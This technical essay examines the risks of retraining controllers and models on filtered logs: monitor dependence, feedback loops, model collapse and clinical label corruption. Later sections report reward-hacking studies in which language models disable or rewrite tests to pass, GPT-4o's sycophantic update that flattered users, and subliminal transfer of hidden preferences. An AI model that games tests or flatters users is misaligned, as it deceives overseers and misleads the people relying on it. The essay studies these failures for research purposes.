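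To test whether the controllers depended on the monitor, they ran each finished controller with the monitor on and then off. The docking monitor enforces a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft approach each other. One kind of monitor hands control to a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and another makes the smallest change to the network's command needed for safety. The table gives the share of successful test runs for controllers trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

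| Task and monitor | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, backup controller | No | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking, backup controller | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, backup controller | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, backup controller | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, backup controller | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D docking, smallest change | No | 96% | 23% |
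| 2D docking, smallest change | Yes | 93% | 80% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers trained with a monitor sometimes come to depend on it, and that any of them could. Even controllers with the same set-up differed in whether they became dependent. Dependence was less likely when each intervention carried a penalty, which fits Phan and colleagues' finding that a network needs some sign that its command was unacceptable. Training with penalties and no monitor gave the best results overall. This is possible in a simulator, where a collision does no damage, but hardly possible on a working spacecraft.

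They also tested a version of substitution, in which the training data contained the monitor's corrected command instead of the network's own. This worked badly with the PPO algorithm. On the pendulum, the PPO controllers lasted an average of 65 of 200 steps without the monitor, and in the 2D docking task with one type of backup monitor, they never docked, with or without the monitor. With another algorithm, SAC, controllers trained on the corrected commands completed all 200 pendulum steps without the monitor and scored slightly higher than any others trained with SAC. However, the pendulum was an easy test for SAC, which also mastered it with no monitor and no penalties. In the docking task, SAC controllers hardly ever docked under any training method.

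An operator who retrains from logs can mistake a controller's dependence on its monitor for competence. One set of controllers docked in 92% of runs with the monitor and 34% without it. With the monitor on, an average run lasted 483 steps, and the monitor intervened in 137 of them. An in-bounds filter would discard those 137 steps and keep the other 346 as examples of good control. Nearly all of those examples would come from runs that ended in a successful docking, although the network usually could not have docked without the monitor.

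## Feedback loops over repeated retraining

The fourth premise is that what holds for one round of retraining holds for many. It can fail because the network changes between rounds, and the data and the filter may change with it. Three kinds of feedback loop can carry an error from one round into the next.

In a performative loop, the model's outputs change the situations that later data describe. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a self-label loop, the model's outputs become training targets for its successor, even if the outside world stays the same. In a filter loop, engineers refit the filter to the data it accepted, so each selection sets the standard for the next one.

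A machine can have several of these loops at once. A controller that retrains on its own in-bounds pairs has a self-label loop, and it also has a performative loop because its commands determine where the machine goes. It has no filter loop as long as the bounds stay fixed, which is an advantage over Abeloe's similarity filter.

### A filter refitted to its own selections

Suppose a filter saves a sensor reading only if it lies within two standard deviations of the mean of the stored data, and the newly saved readings replace the store each round. At the start, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a filter cuts off a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at c standard deviations on each side, the variance of what remains is

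σ² × [1 − 2cφ(c)/(2Φ(c) − 1)]

where φ and Φ are the normal density and cumulative distribution, as in Heckman's formula. For c = 2, the fraction is 4 × 0.0540/0.9545 = 0.226. The remaining variance is 0.774, so the standard deviation of the store falls to 0.880 after one round.

What happens next depends on where new readings come from. If they keep arriving from the original distribution, the filter now cuts at 2 × 0.880 = 1.76, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.822. The next cut is at 1.64, and so on. The process settles at the value s that reproduces itself:

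s² = 1 − 4sφ(2s)/(2Φ(2s) − 1), which gives s ≈ 0.726

The filter then cuts at 1.45 times the original standard deviation and rejects 14.7% of ordinary readings, up from 4.6% in the first round. Those readings never return to the training data, although nothing is wrong with them.

If each round's readings instead come from a normal model fitted to the previous round's store, the source narrows along with the filter. The filter always cuts at two current standard deviations from the mean, so each round multiplies the standard deviation by 0.8796. After ten rounds, it is 0.8796¹⁰ = 0.277 of its original value.

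| Round | Stored spread, unchanged inputs | Rejected | Stored spread, inputs from fitted model | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 4.6% | 0.88 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 7.9% | 0.77 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 10.0% | 0.68 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 12.4% | 0.53 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 14.3% | 0.28 | 4.6% |

The collapse is faster when the inputs come from the fitted model, and it is also harder to notice because the rejection rate stays at 4.6% throughout. Yet if the original readings came back after round ten, the filter would reject 58% of them. With unchanged inputs, the rejection rate triples over the rounds, which an operator might see.

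A working controller probably falls somewhere between the two cases, because its network affects some of what the sensors measure, such as a rover's distance from the wall, but not other things, such as the weather. If retraining on mid-corridor scans makes the rover keep closer to the middle, its next scans will be more alike. The calculation also assumes a very large number of readings and an exactly normal distribution, so the percentages would differ on a real machine.

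### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of the performative loop. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with weights θ. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

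Here ℓ is the loss on one example. Ordinary retraining does something slightly different. It takes the data that the old model brought about and finds the best weights for those:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A stable point is a set of weights that retraining leaves unchanged, because a model with those weights is already the best one for the data it produces.

Retraining may never reach such a point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. Retraining fits each new model to the outcomes the last one caused, but the new forecast changes the outcome again. The forecasts therefore alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and each one is wrong. Traffic forecasts could work like this if every driver avoided a road with a predicted jam.

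Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere by at least γ. Its gradient must change by at most β for each unit of change in the weights or the data. The data must also not depend too strongly on the model. Moving the weights by a distance δ may shift the data distribution by at most εδ, where ε < γ/β. (This ε is unrelated to the error rate in imitation learning.) They measure the shift as the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

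Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of what it was. Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same limits.

Like DAgger's proof, the theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution of data, which would not hold for a machine whose motors wear. Keeping old data may help retraining converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024)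 proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems.

### Stable but wrong

Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a stable point need not have the lowest performative risk. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on a visible feature x, which is +1 or −1, and on the model's forecast. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Retraining leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε), but performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

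With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable value is 0.143 and the lowest-risk value is 0.25. When x is +1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 64.3%, and heads comes up 64.3% of the time. The lowest-risk model forecasts 75%, but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower, 0.2250 compared with 0.2296, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. An operator might reasonably prefer the stable model despite its higher performative risk, because its forecast matches how often heads comes up.

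Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the two solutions are close when the model has little influence on its data. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data.

Self-labels are an extreme case because the targets move exactly as far as the network's outputs. In the oven example, the network commands a temperature θ of 230 °C for a dish that needs 180 °C. With squared-error loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If every target is the network's own output, raising θ by one degree raises every target by one degree, so ε = 1 and the condition just fails. Every temperature is then a stable point, including 230 °C.

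If an expert supplies one target in five in each round, ε falls to 0.8, the condition holds, and the only stable point is the expert's 180 °C. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the command goes from 230 °C to 220 °C, then 212 °C, and reaches about 185 °C after ten rounds. A modest supply of independent targets is enough to correct this fault eventually, provided that some are for this dish.

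### False alarms that become correct labels

Hospital records can hide a model's mistakes from the people who retrain it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 records from intensive care, where about 10% of patients died. In their scenario, a model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctors believe it, they give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a death, so the wrong prediction looks correct. If the model fails to predict a death, the record is unaffected, because that patient dies anyway.

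A simplified calculation shows how this can grow. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal care, and that the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. If doctors always follow the model, the records show 280 deaths instead of 100, and no false alarms. Engineers who want a rate of 20% would then lower the alarm threshold until the model flagged 20% of the 720 recorded survivors, which is another 144 people. The true false positive rate would rise from 20% to 36%, and then to 49% a round later, while the recorded rate kept returning to 20%.

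Adam and colleagues reset the threshold using all the data collected so far, including the original training data, which the model could not corrupt. The false positive rate on untouched test data still rose with the number of updates. It rose even faster when they kept the threshold fixed, so resetting it was not the only cause.

Meanwhile the model's AUC stayed stable. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Mislabelling of this kind mostly shifts patients' risk scores relative to the alarm threshold and leaves their ranking about the same, so an operator who monitored only AUC would not notice the problem.

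The feedback loop also changed which models did best. Adam and colleagues found that random forests (collections of decision trees) retrained each year on correct labels did much better than a forest trained once on the earliest records. When the model's predictions corrupted the labels, the forest trained only once did better. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for the same hospital's data. Keeping the original training data slowed the rise in false positives.

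The false positive rate also rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time. Having doctors trust the model less as its errors increased helped with one type of model but not with random forests.

Of three rules for dropping suspect records, the best discarded every new patient for whom the model had predicted death. It performed nearly as well as an ideal rule based on knowledge of which labels were wrong. Dropping only the records with low-confidence predictions did worse than dropping positive records at random, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. The best rule's success should be interpreted with some caution, because on these data it improved AUC even without a feedback loop. Still, it selects records in almost the opposite way to an in-bounds filter, because it removes those that the model's output could have influenced.

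In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) extended the simulations to neural networks and to data on income and credit risk. They assumed the worst case, in which every false positive is relabelled as positive. Engineers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A threshold with a rate of 0.09 performed slightly worse at the start but better on average after 2002. At higher false positive rates, networks with more layers deteriorated more, because they can fit the wrong labels more closely.

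In the same study, human correction helped more than its effect on the error count would suggest. When people corrected a random half of the errors from a model with a false positive rate of 0.2, it held up much better than an uncorrected model with a rate of 0.1. Raising the threshold removes only the borderline false alarms, whereas random correction also removes some of the confident ones.

Adam and colleagues point out that hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which doctors never see its predictions. Silent trials, the medical equivalent of shadow mode, cannot reveal error amplification because the unseen predictions cannot change patient records.

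### Correct warnings that erase themselves

A useful model can also damage its own training data. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of dying, a model raises an alarm for each of them, and treatment cuts the risk to 10%. The records show ten deaths. A model retrained on these records would rate similar patients as low-risk and raise no alarm, and 40 of the next 100 would die. If engineers then retrained on only the new records, the alarm would return, so the model would alternate as the traffic forecast did. Adam and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from error amplification, because the predictions that distort the labels are correct.

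Vaid and colleagues (2023) studied this effect by simulating model deployment and retraining with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. HealthITAnalytics' *Predictive Models May Negatively Impact the Performance of Future Tools* summarises their explanation: doctors act on a prediction, the improved outcome enters the patient's record, and such records become a new baseline for training. Because the same records can be used to train quite different models, one successful tool can make it harder to build another. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed theoretically that if a risk score already guides treatment, a replacement fitted to the resulting data is miscalibrated.

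There is less evidence from deployed models. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) looked at retraining after a model had entered clinical practice and suggested that removing outcomes the model may have affected could reduce the contamination.

Hospitals can still benefit from retraining when conditions change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model was trained on records from 2016 and 2017, and the simulation ran from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model's average AUC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892. Because the simulation used past records, it does not show what would happen once staff acted on the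 predictions.

### How self-labels amplify a bias

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) isolated the self-label loop by drawing inputs from the same distribution in every round. In each round, people label m new examples, the current model labels k others, and a new model trains on these examples and all the earlier data.

Whether a bias grows depends on how the model chooses among uncertain answers. In one of their examples, a data set has pictures of female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model is most accurate if it always answers "nurse", but it then labels every new picture that way, and the share of nurses in the data rises. A model that randomly answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes but leaves the proportion unchanged.

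Let δ be the most by which training adds to a bias already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total increase can never exceed

δ × (m + k)/m

provided that δ does not grow as the data set does. If people label half the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and if they label a fifth, it is 5δ. The formula gives no limit when m is zero, which is the position of an operator who adds nothing but in-bounds self-labels.

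The first test used small colour pictures, half of which showed dogs. It began with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the additions, the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the data set was growing. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. Training a model on its own labels can therefore be almost harmless, and even useful, if the model starts with little bias and people keep adding labels.

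The second test used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. The average was about 70%, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this share rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the additions, and to 95% when it labelled half. Most of the bias therefore appeared in the first training, before any feedback. The formula could not have ruled out any increase, because with δ at about 20 points it allows a rise of 40 or 100 points, and either would take the share past 100%.

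In a third test, language models completed sentences using either nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the more likely ones, or beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. A controller that always gives its best command is closer to beam search. Where several commands would be acceptable, it would always give the one slightly favored in the data, and its self-labels would then preserve that pattern.

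### The dispute over model collapse

The best-known claim about repeated training on self-generated data concerns generative models, which produce new text or images. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe "model collapse", the deterioration that occurs over generations when each model trains on the output of the last. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety.

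One cause is chance. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 examples in the data and a model generates 1,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A next model trained only on those examples would then have no way to recover the situation. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

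Sampling error alone usually reduces the variance slowly, though. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time, and more slowly with more samples. The two-standard-deviation filter removes 23% of the variance every round when its inputs come from the fitted model, regardless of the number of samples.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopaedia text, had it write a replacement data set, and repeated this for several generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Beam search may account for some of the damage, since the models used it to write their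 data and it was the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's tests.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in practice new data are usually added to the old data rather than replacing them. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to the earlier data. The larger size of the accumulated data set explains only part of the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with a synthetic set of matching size.

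They explain the difference with linear regression, where each model labels the same inputs and adds fresh random noise. If the first model's expected error is E, the error of model n is

- nE if new data replace old data
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Data from round n make up only 1/n of the accumulated set, so their noise adds only E/n² to the squared error. The tenth model's error is 10E with replacement but only 1.55E with accumulation.

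Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that new data replaces old data, and their *Author Correction* (2025) fixed an error in how the paper had stated that assumption. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as having avoided collapse if its error stays bounded, even at 1.6 times the original. Later work has concentrated on how much real data a model needs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and names keeping old data and adding new real data in each round as two remedies. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating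 data can add so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. However, a recent review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describes collapse as a problem at any scale and with even very small shares of synthetic data, which is hard to reconcile with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results.

The more important limit for a filtered controller is that Gerstgrasser and colleagues only used models that sampled their outputs, and left filtered data and fixed outputs for future work. Their proof relies on noise that is equally likely to push the model in either direction, whereas a filter pushes it in the same direction every time.

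Suppose each round's readings come from a normal model fitted to the whole store, and the operator adds those that pass the two-standard-deviation rule to the store in equal batches instead of replacing it. After ten rounds, the spread is 79% of the original, compared with 28% when each batch replaces the store. But it keeps falling toward zero, reaching 62% after 100 rounds. If the operator instead keeps the original data at half of the store in every round, the spread settles at 90%.

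## Outputs that pass the check and are still wrong

The first premise behind the in-bounds filter is that an output within bounds is worth imitating. The oven's 230 °C command was safe because it stayed below the 250 °C limit, but it was incorrect because it burned the dinner. The monitor can also reject a correct command, as it would if a pizza needed 280 °C.

User approval also produces false accepts, though of a different kind from those that bounds produce. Suppose an oven command is within the temperature limit, and the chicken comes out golden but raw at the bone. If the cook praises the oven before carving, the command has passed both checks even though it was wrong.

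### Moving the limit

An operator who finds too many false accepts can tighten the bounds, but this also discards correct outputs. Suppose an oven's network gives 900 correct commands and 100 wrong ones, with the temperatures in each group normally distributed. The correct commands average 190 °C with a standard deviation of 25 °C, and the wrong ones average 220 °C with a standard deviation of 40 °C.

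| Upper limit | Right commands saved | Right commands discarded | False accepts | Wrong share of saved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 °C | 247 | 653 | 13 | 5.0% |
| 200 °C | 590 | 310 | 31 | 5.0% |
| 225 °C | 827 | 73 | 55 | 6.2% |
| 250 °C | 893 | 7 | 77 | 7.9% |
| 275 °C | 900 | 0 | 92 | 9.3% |

Raising the limit from 250 °C to 275 °C recovers seven right commands and admits 15 more wrong ones. Lowering it from 225 °C to 200 °C removes 24 wrong commands but also 237 right ones, all of them for hot dishes. Lowering it again to 175 °C discards more than half of the remaining right commands without reducing the share of wrong commands in the saved data. A command that is too cool for its dish passes any upper limit that the right command would pass, so lowering the limit can't remove such a mistake without also rejecting the right command.

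If the check uses only temperature, the operator can only choose among the rows of this table. A check that also depended on the dish could reject 230 °C for a custard and accept it for bread, which would reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Approval from users, and an update that OpenAI withdrew

Abeloe's user-approval rule lets a person catch a burned dinner that the bounds would miss, but people also approve things because they look right or are pleasant to hear.

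OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, although with a different training method. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. The update included several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, one of which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

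The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause this. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

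Abeloe's rule turns responses that the user liked into fixed training targets. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new responses and is trained on their scores. User ratings supplied one of several reward signals for that scoring. A thumbs-down could therefore count against a response, whereas an approval filter would only leave it out. Because training scored new responses as the model changed, it could also push the model towards answers more flattering than any a user had rated. Fitting a fixed set of approved answers doesn't in itself create that pressure. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned ratings into scores for new responses.

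OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its other tests missed the problem. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to revealing a fault that came partly from training on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

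The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numerical results look good.

### A filter that let through one cheat in eighty

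A language model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The researchers can count these cheats exactly because they can always check separately whether the solution is right.

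They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were cheats. They fine-tuned smaller models on the 15,599 solutions and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. After fine-tuning, several of the other six learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. It nearly always cheated by disabling the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat without the saved examples changed the puzzle's target number. One larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, hardly cheated.

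The false accepts did little visible harm on their own, since the models cheated on almost no problems right after fine-tuning. The damage came when a later training stage rewarded the same flaw that the filter had missed. An operator would repeat this arrangement by using loose bounds first as a filter and then as a reward for a controller that samples its commands.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. More cheats generally led to earlier cheating. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time with the cleanest set and about 45% to 52% with the others, but Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with all three. Reducing the number of false accepts can therefore reduce cheating substantially or only delay it, depending on the model.

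### When every saved answer is correct

Removing every false accept may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with programming problems in which one of the listed test cases had an incorrect expected answer. To pass every test, a model had to write code that returned that answer for that input.

The experiment had three steps:

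1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special treatment of the incorrect ones. It cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. The researchers generated ten responses to each problem, selected ones that didn't cheat, and removed any remaining cheats with a second language model and by hand. This left 146 honest solutions.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those solutions, with the instruction to pass the tests removed.

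On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. Training on the same honest solutions with the instruction left in the data made the model cheat less.

The saved responses included the model's written reasoning as well as its code. Half of them mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Because the instruction had been removed, training on these responses taught the model to reason about passing tests without being asked. The filter checked only the final code, so it couldn't screen out this reasoning.

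The filter may have missed some cheats. Azarbal and colleagues found two or three that the second model had overlooked, but they also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where identifying a cheat didn't require a judge. More importantly, they didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated often to begin with, and training them on the same solutions without the instruction reduced cheating, though by less than training with the instruction left in.

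*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, later work by the same group, reverses the mismatch between the two instructions to discourage this kind of behaviour.

The result doesn't carry over directly, because a controller writes no reasoning, but a log can still leave out something that shaped the outputs. For example, a rover might have a "hurry" mode that makes it drive fast but within bounds, and the log might record its scans and commands but not the mode. A network retrained on those pairs would learn to hurry all the time. A check on the commands alone would not find the fault, because every saved command was acceptable when the rover gave it.

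### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards any response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining responses. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

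Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that produces the preference. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. One training step on the squared error moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes in the direction of d, multiply the two:

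d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so copying the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. This change can also affect the student's answers about animals. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so copying the same numbers could move it in an unrelated direction. The calculation holds only for small changes, and it doesn't give the strength of the effect.

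Later experiments found that the strength of subliminal learning varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They found that the effect peaked at intermediate sizes of the added set and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the standing instruction matched the one in its training data, but in 13.0% when the researchers left it out.

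Feng and colleagues dispute the peak. When they tuned the training step size separately for each set-up, the effect weakened steadily as the added set of weights grew. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained the smallest added set and 3% when they trained every weight. They report each set-up at the step size that gave the strongest preference, so 87% is nearer to a worst case than a typical result. With far more data, training every weight also passed on the preference.

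Sharing a base model now looks like a strong influence on transfer, but not a strict requirement. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because the student must share the internal structures that turned the teacher's preference into a pattern of numbers. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students whose teacher came from the same model showed a stronger preference than any comparison student, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

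Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had started a list with each number. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models. These frequencies are a property of the whole data set, so a filter that examines one pair at a time, as the in-bounds filter does, can pass every pair and still preserve them.

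An operator could meet the shared-base condition by accident, by retraining from a controller's factory weights on pairs logged by a later version. The later version is then the teacher, and any fault it has acquired is part of d. In principle, pairs logged in open corridors could pass on a fault that appears only in tight corners. If the operator instead retrains from the later version's weights, d is zero and training on that version's outputs changes nothing.

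There is little direct evidence that this happens in controllers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier research as confined to language models, although Feng and colleagues mention a small test that Cloud and colleagues ran on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The loose bounds are a much more pressing concern for a rover.

### What would make the check good enough

These results arguably show the danger of poor checks, and filtering may be worthwhile when the check is accurate and independent. The large gains that language models made from training on verified answers support this. However, both conditions are hard to meet for a controller.

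Accuracy involves two rates. Let p_w be the probability that a wrong output passes the check and p_r the probability that a right one does. Then

(wrong ÷ right in the saved data) = (wrong ÷ right in the full log) × p_w/p_r

The filter reduces the share of wrong commands in the data only if p_w, the fraction of wrong commands that pass, is smaller than p_r, the fraction of right commands that pass. For the oven with a 250 °C limit, p_w is 0.77 and p_r is 0.99, so the filter lowers the share of wrong commands only from 10% to 7.9%. If a check using a probe in the cooked food passed 5% of wrong commands and 95% of right ones, the share would fall to 0.6%.

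A check's average error rate can hide errors concentrated in one kind of situation. A fixed check gives the same result each time the same pair comes up, so a check that misses one wrong command in 20 may be missing every wrong command for one dish. Retraining would then preserve that fault even if the average was good. An operator would need to measure p_w and p_r separately for each important kind of situation, using outputs that someone had judged without relying on the check.

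*Steering RL Training* gives some evidence that the kind of errors a monitor makes matters more than the number. The paper describes a small language model trained on programming problems in which it could overwrite the function that tested its code. With no countermeasure, the model cheated 79% of the time. Penalising responses flagged by a monitor that was right 90% of the time, and whose errors were random, cut this to 15% on average. With a monitor that read the model's internal activity, cheating fell to zero, even though that monitor was right only 80% of the time. The paper reports only three runs of each set-up, and a single bad run probably accounts for much of the 15%, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

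The same researchers tried discarding flagged responses, which is closer to what an in-bounds filter does. Even with a perfect monitor, the model cheated 0.9% of the time, compared with about zero with penalties. Some responses gave a correct solution but also tried to overwrite the test. The monitor let these responses through because their solutions were correct, and such responses became more common during training. A cheating rate of 0.9% is still far below 79%, so this result supports filtering with a good check more than it counts against it.

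An independent check shouldn't fail for the same reasons as the network. Suppose a faulty thermometer causes half of the oven's 100 wrong commands, and the check uses the same thermometer. The check passes all 50 of those commands and 5% of the other 50. If it also passes 95% of the right commands, 5.8% of the saved commands are wrong, ten times the share with the separate food probe. A checking network trained on the same mislabelled examples as the controller would have a similar weakness. Independence also requires engineers to keep some test out of training altogether. Khalifa and colleagues did this by checking the arithmetic separately from the test that the models could rewrite.

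Even a check like this helps only when judging an output is easier than producing it. If engineers knew the right temperature for every dish, they could train on those temperatures and wouldn't need the filter. Measuring the result afterwards is often easier, as with the food probe, but one result may depend on many commands. A patient's blood glucose at noon reflects breakfast, exercise and several hours of insulin doses, so a normal reading doesn't show that each dose was right.

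## What to save instead, and how to correct for what is missing

Even a perfect check doesn't provide a right command for a breach, so an operator who keeps the breaches also has to decide what the network should learn from them. There are five main options:

| What to save from a breach | What the network learns from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input, rejected command and reason for rejection | Nothing directly, but engineers can see where the network fails | Somebody's time to go through the records |
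| Input and the baseline's substitute command | The substitute, as a target | The network may become as cautious as the baseline |
| Input and an expert's correction | The correction, as a target | The expert's time |
| Input, rejected command and a penalty | The penalty, through reinforcement learning | A reward formula, and trial and error to find a better command |
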